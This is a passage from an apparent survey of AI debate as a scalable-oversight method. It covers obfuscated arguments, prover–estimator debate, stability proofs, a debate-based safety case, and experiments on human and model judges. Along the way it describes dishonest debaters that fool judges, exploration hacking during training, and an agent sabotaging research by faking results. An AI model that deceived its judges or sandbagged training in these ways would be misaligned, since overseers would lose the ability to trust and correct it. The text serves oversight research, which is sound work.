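Bob caught the false count of primes because he could count the primes in each half of the range, so he always knew which half to dispute. He would have struggled to do the same with Lucas's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1. After 1876, mathematicians knew that it had factors but not what they were. At least one had to be below its square root, which is about 12.1 billion. Someone arguing that the number was prime could have claimed that it had no factor up to 6 billion and none from there to 12.1 billion. Lucas would have known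 that one of those claims was false, but to find out which, he would have had to do some of the work that later took Cole three years of Sundays.

### The 100-step argument again

Suppose the 100-step argument has exactly one faulty step, and neither debater knows where it is, so each step looks 99 per cent likely to be true. If Bob challenges a step at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the judge will examine a sound step and rule for Alice.

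In the earlier version of this example, Bob could name the faulty step and the judge misjudged 5 per cent of steps. The judge is the same in this version, but the results look very different.

| What Bob knows | Chance that a sound argument passes | Chance that an argument with one faulty step passes |
|---|---|---|
| Which step is faulty | 95% | 5% |
| Only that some step is faulty | 95% | 94% |

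A judge who never makes mistakes is hardly better off. If the judge starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, finding that a random step is correct lowers that only to 49.7 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to check that many steps doesn't need a debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

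Bob can tell the judge that he's sure there is a mistake somewhere but doesn't know where, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this claim, a true conclusion that needs a long argument can never win, and if the judge ignores it, obfuscated arguments win.

This contradicts the 2018 assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alice only needs statements that neither debater can settle, but Bob has to settle them to refute her. The PSPACE theorem avoided this problem by assuming that Bob had unlimited computing power and could always find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever shortcuts would let a real AI find its way through arguments far too long to write out, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only quick computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA,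 which is essentially NP with a judge who can also check things at random. In theory, then, Bob adds very little to what Alice could prove alone.

### Answers that fell short

A judge could refuse any argument of a form that could support a false conclusion equally well. This works against the argument that Lucas's number is prime because Bob can't name a factor. Everyone can see that finding a factor is hard, so his failure means little, whereas a mistake in a short proof that the number has factors would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano expected judges to recognise this kind of trick.

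Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in the physics debates, because honest arguments were also long and could also fail at any step. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 steps when only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. In some honest arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement about any step was whether it was certain or 96 per cent likely. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask. Rejecting all such arguments would keep out many of the difficult true conclusions that debate is meant to help with, along with the false ones.

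Another possible test is whether an argument reflects how the debater reached the conclusion. Obfuscated arguments fail this test, but so do many honest ones. A physicist may recognise the right answer from years of solving similar problems and then have to give a much longer explanation to someone without that experience. Barnes and Christiano suspected that experts can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of far more things than they can prove step by step to a layperson.

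A reader of *Debate update* suggested that Bob start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that Bob could explain his suspicion to the judge. Bob might be suspicious only because problems of this type usually have neater solutions using energy. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that an argument about mechanics might look fishy for that reason, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge who knows no physics would have the same difficulty in every debate about physics.

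In the pipes example, the judge could prefer the argument about perpetual motion, which is shorter and more convincing. But then the judge has to weigh two whole arguments on an unfamiliar subject, which debate was meant to avoid by narrowing the dispute to one small claim. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

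An argument is much safer if its conclusion holds despite a few mistakes. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 20 of its 100 supporting steps are wrong. If it is false, checking 14 steps at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted when an argument is short or robust in this way, but they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. They began to look for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without having to justify every conclusion through debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later designed a new kind of debate around a similar robustness requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

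### Whether trained models do this

Barnes and Christiano's evidence consists of arguments that people wrote. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in them. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce such arguments at will. The team had written several, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at writing them with practice. The honest debaters may also have made their task harder by relying on fragile arguments when they had several independent reasons available.

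Later descriptions of the trials are less cautious. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 paper states that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the trials and that debaters are likely to settle into it in some settings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an honest opponent who can do no better than guess and calls the search for a remedy an active area of research.

Nobody appears to have reported trained AI debaters producing obfuscated arguments, but there have been few opportunities to see it. When Elasky and Nakasako described their own work on debate, they knew of no published study that had used reinforcement learning to train language models to debate before a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters this way on mathematics problems in 2026, and they describe cruder tricks, such as inventing quotations from the opponent's solution and quibbling over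 the wording of a problem.

Those tricks may be one reason obfuscated arguments haven't appeared. Barnes and Christiano noted that in debates without a fixed structure, a dishonest debater gains less from an obfuscated argument, because evasion and ambiguity already work. They turned to flaws that nobody can locate after finding remedies for most of the easier tricks. A model in training will likewise tend to learn the easiest way to fool its judge, so obfuscated arguments might become common only when judges are good enough to reject bluffing and invented quotations.

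Researchers could also overlook obfuscated arguments when they do occur, because most experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't show whether anyone found the real mistake, and that few datasets mark where the mistake is. It presents five that do, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. With these, a researcher can tell whether an honest debater lost because it never found the flaw or because it found the flaw but couldn't convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues expect obfuscation to become a bigger problem as questions get harder, but note that other researchers disagree about how much it matters.

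## Prover–estimator debate: a protocol for flaws that nobody can locate

Obfuscated arguments win because the rules require Bob to name a faulty step that he can't find. Theorists first tried making Alice write out her argument in enough detail that Bob could always find the faulty step. More recently, they have dropped the requirement that he name it.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed the detailed version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They treat human judgment as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step without revealing how. The judge can consult it only a few times, because people's time is expensive.

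In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps university students learn, and tells Alice to collect the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and then do the statistics. Much of this is mechanical, but the oracle has to judge whether a study has a clear flaw.

Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, predicting what people would answer wherever the plan calls for human judgment. Bob compares the steps with his own predictions and can stop her at one he thinks is wrong. Human raters get involved only after he stops her. If Alice predicted that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study, the raters look at that study, and she wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75 per cent.

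Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly efficient because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater. If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human answers doesn't grow with *T*.

That number can still be large. When people's answers vary, it depends on how sensitive the result is to small shifts in those answers. With the settings in the published protocol, one dispute takes about 20 million human answers, even if the result never shifts by more than the answers do. Those settings were chosen for a proof, and a practical version could need far fewer. By comparison, an ordinary poll needs only about 400 answers to estimate a share to within five percentage points.

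The writing is the bigger burden. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, answering in advance any objection Bob might raise. A model that has learned to recognise good answers from millions of examples might need an impossibly long explanation to justify a single answer to a person.

In debates like the one about the false count of primes, Alice writes out only the branch in dispute rather than the whole argument. If she splits each claim into ten and the debate lasts six rounds, the full argument has a million pieces, but she states only 60. However, Bob has to know which of the ten to dispute, and he can only guess when the argument is obfuscated, as in the argument that Lucas's number is prime.

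### Bob as an estimator

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed Bob's role. In their prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, argues for an answer and chooses which subclaim to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims, with a rule for combining them (for example, that all of them must hold).
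3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A computer draws a set of true-or-false answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then hold. This tests his new estimates against his old one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true.

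Suppose Bob gave a claim a 70 per cent probability and Alice called that too low. She gains 0.3 points if the claim comes out true, in the random draw or in the person's verdict, and loses 0.7 if it comes out false. If she had called his estimate too high, she would lose 0.3 if the claim came out true and gain 0.7 if it came out false. Calling it about right scores zero. Bob's score is always the negative of hers. On average, then, Alice gains only when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named.

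Later rounds count more, so Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end. At the start, Alice also gets a small bonus if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. When both debaters are honest, she gets only this bonus.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer is fairly sure it contains bugs but can't say where, and the programmer probably couldn't either. Under the new rules, the reviewer can express exactly that degree of doubt.

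### The 100-step argument with estimates

Suppose again that one of the 100 steps is faulty and neither debater knows which. Under the earlier rules, Bob had a 1 per cent chance of picking it. Now he can say he believes that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is faulty, and that each step is 99 per cent likely to be sound.

These estimates are consistent because every draw from Bob's probabilities contains one faulty step, so the conclusion always fails, as he predicted. But he has to specify that exactly one step fails. If he treated the steps as independent, all 100 would hold in 37 per cent of draws, and Alice could gain by calling his estimate for the conclusion too low.

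Alice then has to pick a step and bet against Bob's 99 per cent.

| Alice's bet | If the step is sound (99 times in 100) | If the step is faulty (once in 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too low" | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| "Too high" | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |

Whichever step Alice picks, she gains nothing on average, because Bob knows as much about the flaw's location as she does, even though he still hasn't found it.

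If Bob knew less than Alice, the protocol could fail. Suppose Alice had planted the error in step 37 and Bob couldn't tell. She could call his estimate of 99 per cent too high, show the person the error, and gain 0.99 points. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about such cases, Irving replied that Bob has to know what Alice knows. Developers could try to ensure this by using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's context or reasoning. Irving didn't expect it to hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

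### Arguments that survive small errors

Now suppose that all 100 steps are sound and Alice knows it, but Bob lies. He can give the same estimates as before. Alice picks any step, says his estimate of 99 per cent is too low, and gains 0.01 points when the person confirms the step. She therefore earns almost nothing for a sound argument, compared with nothing for an obfuscated argument of the same shape.

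Alice does much better when her conclusion doesn't depend on every piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support, say 60 out of 90. To deny that a majority supports it, a lying Bob has to claim that at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. He must therefore give at least one of them a probability of 75 per cent or less of being right. Alice picks that study and gains at least 0.25 points.

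They call this property stability and measure it with a number, *ρ*. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than *ε*, the conclusion's probability can be off by at most *ρ* × *ε*. When *ρ* is low, small errors in the subclaims cause only a small error in the conclusion. This is the definition in the July 2026 version of their paper, which corrected an error in the original theorem.

| Argument | Probability a lying Bob can give each supporting subclaim | Alice's gain when a person checks one | *ρ* |
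|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all of which must hold | 99% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Majority of papers, 50 of 99 in favour | 98% | 0.02 | 50 |
| Majority of studies, 60 of 90 in favour | 75% | 0.25 | 4 |

The difference compounds with every round, because the number of debates that developers must run before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as *ρᵈ*, where *d* is the number of rounds. For three rounds, *ρᵈ* is 64 if *ρ* is 4 and a million if *ρ* is 100.

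Many questions people would like to ask an AI have unstable arguments. "Most of this program's features work" can be stable, because Alice can supply hundreds of tests and a few misleading ones won't change the conclusion. "This program has no security hole" is unstable if it depends on every part in a list being secure. Contracts have the same problem, since one bad clause can ruin the whole thing. Checking long contracts was a motivating example in the 2023 paper.

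Alice can sometimes make an argument stable by adding independent evidence. If she supports a subclaim with three independent pieces of evidence that are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. But if all three come from the same faulty dataset, the majority is no better than one of them. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so developers would have to establish it another way. For mathematical subclaims, which usually depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for Lean proofs instead.

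### What the theorem guarantees

A checking procedure needs two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that true claims can win, and soundness means that false claims rarely do.

Completeness in prover–estimator debate requires that Alice's argument is stable and that she knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. She can then earn at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ points on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. With a *ρ* of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1/256 of a point.

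Soundness concerns an Alice who sometimes lies. If she answers a tenth of the questions wrongly, a good enough Bob can hold her score to about nine-tenths of that 1/256, and more computing power brings him closer to this limit. The limit holds whether or not her arguments are stable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. Developers would also notice the problem, because Alice's average score would stay below the known threshold.

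The soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a lying Alice can still win a particular debate. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has during real training. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce a similar Bob.

He may also need a great deal of computing power. The proof's upper limit on it grows about eightfold with every subclaim Alice adds to a round, so the factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and an 82-digit number for the 90 drug studies. A trained model might need far less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

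Barnes, who had run the trials with people, admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes pointed out that a judge could always avoid accepting false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

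Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find the result significant, because they may not have realised that the problem only prevents true claims from winning. Both seem right about what the protocol does. It removes the reward for an argument with a hidden flaw, which is progress over a protocol that rewards one. But debate was supposed to help people accept difficult true conclusions, and many of those may depend on every step of an argument being correct.

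### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he draws a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, until a person judges the last one.

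Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. If a majority don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one in four chance of exposing her. Checking eleven has about a 96 per cent chance. If she claims only 50 of the 99, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. He objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if she is right.

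A debate of *d* rounds catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With a *ρ* of 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so 191 debates are enough to catch it 95 per cent of the time. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking the whole bottom level would mean judging 970,299 subclaims.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than the 2025 prover–estimator protocol. They hold for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, the right strategy for Bob depended on how Alice behaved, which makes training harder. Bob also no longer needs to estimate anything, so the 82-digit factor disappears.

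Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box. To be right 95 per cent of the time about the argument with 100 steps that must all hold, Bob and the judge together need at least 90 answers, including those Bob predicts for himself. That is close to the 95 checks that a judge needed in the earlier calculation. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Alternatively, a protocol could use some knowledge of how human judgment works, but they doubt that anyone could read human judgment like a program's code.

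Li and colleagues describe the ban on sensitive arguments as a natural restriction when each step relies on fuzzy human judgment. That is reasonable for a claim about what the scientific literature supports, but less convincing for an engineer's claim that a bridge will stand, which may depend on dozens of separate parts all holding.

In this protocol, Bob has to know how the subclaims combine but not whether any of them is true, so he needs no knowledge of the subject. If they combine by majority vote, a few lines of code could replace him. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will be equally capable, or that one of them will be truthful.

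A 1992 theorem showed that a single AI with unlimited computing power could convince a weak judge of any true answer in PSPACE. But the theorem fails when some steps depend on an oracle such as human judgment, which is why theorists turned to debate. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers changed. The AI first commits to its answers with a checksum, a short code that makes later changes hard to hide. The judge then spot-checks some of the answers. If the result can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of them, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks per dispute-free run, plus some overhead for reliability.

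Their approach needs a complete description of the procedure before the AI starts, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice break down her argument as she goes. Still, both results suggest that robust arguments are fairly easy to check with or without an opponent. A second debater helps most when an argument is fragile and the debater knows where the flaw is.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that has been trained with a protocol such as prover–estimator debate and does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets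 the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

The case rests on four claims, and the theorems about debate support only parts of the first two.

| Claim | Support in the sketch | What developers would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good players exist at a limited computing cost | That training finds them |
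| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof that the protocol deals with obfuscated arguments | That the relevant questions have stable arguments, and that human answers are reliable enough |
| The agent won't become much less honest in use | Continued debates about its work, with regular retraining | That retraining happens often enough |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | An offline data centre and frequent resets | That sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent could get away with |

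The first claim could fail if the agent deliberately holds back during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training can't reinforce a winning counterargument that the agent never tries. Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to detect exploration hacking but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

The second claim relies on the assumption that human answers reward correctness reliably enough, and systematic mistakes would break it. Suppose that people always accept the faulty step 37. Alice is then rewarded for arguing for the false conclusion, whatever probability Bob gives the step. If he gives it a low probability, she calls his estimate too low and the person sides with her. If he gives it a high probability to match the person's verdict, he has to accept the false conclusion too, or his estimates become inconsistent.

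In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving acknowledged that systematic bias is a big issue. One likely use for scalable oversight is automated safety research, and he noted that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Buhl and colleagues propose measuring human error in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers know the answers. They caution that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, and expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

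Prover–estimator debate also lacks the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano used to deal with ambiguous words, so Alice could again change what "the iceberg" means from one subclaim to the next. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine prover–estimator debate with cross-examination.

They judge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also applies only where serious harm would require many bad actions, which probably excludes the most dangerous superhuman systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because they mostly serve to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

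Experiments are needed to find out how often questions lack stable arguments and how often trained models would exploit this. Irving thinks most oversight experiments since the original work were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges get the right answer almost every time, rather than whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin.

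## Does a second debater help the judge? Experiments from 2022 to 2026

Most researchers have set a lower standard than Barnes wants, and asked whether judges do better with a debate than without one. In the usual experiment, the judge chooses between two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and a debater argues for each. The debaters know something the judge doesn't, either because they can read a text the judge can't see or because they are stronger AI models. The researchers then compare how accurate judges are with debate, with consultancy, and with no help.

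Many of the questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who read the whole story can answer them, but people given only 45 seconds with it usually get the hardest ones wrong. One question asks what an alien ship's main concern is, and the choice is between delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, which is correct, and delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

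### Quotations helped, but arguments didn't

The earliest of these experiments is reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions, each with up to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who could see the story but had only 90 seconds per question. On about half of the questions, where the wrong answer was especially tempting, workers were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the quotations added, and 71.7 per cent with both quotations and arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

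The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and let them decline to answer. Judges who saw the story and quotations chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for those who also read the arguments, and 72.2 per cent after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

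A survey after the first experiment suggests why the arguments didn't help. Workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them, which was reasonable, since half of them were for wrong answers.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story at all. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so that judges saw the same amount of text in both procedures.

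Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without help, but in 91 per cent of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent, so unaided judges would have done little better than chance.

Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and more than a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. Its lies as a consultant were also easy to see through, which makes an opponent less useful. When defending a wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled the judge 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants.

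Michael and colleagues also reviewed the human sessions that judges got wrong. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge didn't manage to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't use important evidence from the story, and in 38 per cent the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Some debates had both problems.

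In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each turn and another model pick the one it predicted the judge would find most convincing. The model that picked wasn't told the right answer. The judges were either people or another copy of GPT-4 Turbo that couldn't see the story being debated.

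| Debaters and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | about 50%, not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | about 50%, not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, a model judging (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

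The most encouraging result was that making debaters more persuasive made the model judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, making the models more persuasive made the judge less accurate, because the extra skill helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

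Human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy fairly well. In Khan and colleagues' study, verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence covered 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater made a weak case, often with badly chosen quotations.

### An opponent, or just the other side?

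In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each debater can reply to the other. In the warehouse fire example, a consultant arguing that the fire was an accident would bring up many of the missing 88 facts even without reading the case for arson.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated the two effects with double consultancy. The judge, a model that couldn't see the story, read one consultancy for each answer, and neither consultant saw what the other wrote.

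| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants who don't reply | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beats a single consultant by 9 points on both sets of questions. Hearing the other side accounts for nearly all of this lead on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. The debaters' replies to each other account for at most 4 points. The theory of debate depends on these replies to lead the judge to the faulty step, but an experiment that compares debate only with a single consultant can't show that they do.

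### Why hidden text makes debate look better

In the alien ship example, the writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive "in a damaged condition". Software can instantly confirm that the quote is in the story. But the writer defending the wrong answer used it to argue that the masters are probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives unharmed. The judge has to decide whether that inference is reasonable, because software can't check it.

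The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this either, but, as in the dormitory example, the judge can take the first writer's failure to quote such a passage as good evidence.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. Similarly, the players in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits couldn't fake a pixel. Few disputes about a business plan or a scientific theory come with evidence this easy to confirm.

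Hiding the text also lowers the baseline accuracy that debate is compared with. A judge who knows nothing about the story starts at about 50 per cent, so almost any genuine quotation helps. Parrish and colleagues' judges, who had the story and some quotations in front of them, were already right about three-quarters of the time, so an honest argument could raise their accuracy less and a misleading one could lower it more.

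Some oversight resembles the hidden-story experiments. A supervisor deciding whether an AI agent misbehaved may have months of server logs and no time to read them. Two debaters could quote the relevant lines, and the supervisor could confirm that each is genuine. Michael and colleagues' human debaters showed the judge only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, which suggests that debate can make good use of a judge's time. But we can learn little from these experiments about a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow the reasoning, as in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates.

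### When nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Weaker models judged stronger ones, and on most of these tasks the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone was much weaker. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden text.

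Debate can lead to more accurate judgments than consultancy and still leave a judge less accurate than they would be alone. Suppose a judge is right 80 per cent of the time alone but believes whatever a consultant argues. If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If the same judge is right 70 per cent of the time with debate, that is 20 points better than with consultancy but 10 points worse than with no help.

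Debate may help human judges more than it helps models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with no hidden text. Human judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Even after debate, people were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, which is too often for their verdicts to be reliable.

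When models judged the same debates without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 per cent on its first answers to 90.4 per cent on its final ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

### A critic for code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* investigates why debate helps some model judges and not others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and apply it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the proposer and gives reasons. A weaker model, the judge, receives the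 problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct.

This is close to how a developer might use debate to grade a model's work, and nothing is hidden from the judge. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution with no critic.

Elasky and colleagues didn't use plain accuracy, because a judge can score well on it without checking anything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 70 per cent accurate. They used a measure called macro-F1, which scores the two verdicts separately and averages the results. The score for "correct" is

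F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. For the judge who accepts everything, this is 140/170, or 0.82. The score for "incorrect" is zero, because the judge never identifies a wrong solution, so the average is only 0.41.

Debate improved this measure for three of the five pairs of models. The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

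| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
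| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two changes in smaller digits, +1.4 and −0.2, could be due to chance. The gain for the first pair is less certain than it looks, because it fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. The critic could give the judge something specific to test, as in Leike's codebase example.

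Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge treated the critic's view as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge often did its own checking when it heard only from the proposer, but mostly summarised both sides once there was a critic. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Because they tested only five pairs, they present the rule as a hypothesis.

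In all five pairs, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them. It solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems and judged 76 to 91 per cent of solutions correctly. The comparison favours checking, because a guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a programming problem. The advantage also didn't predict where debate would help, since the two pairs that gained nothing had it too. Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge in its pair.

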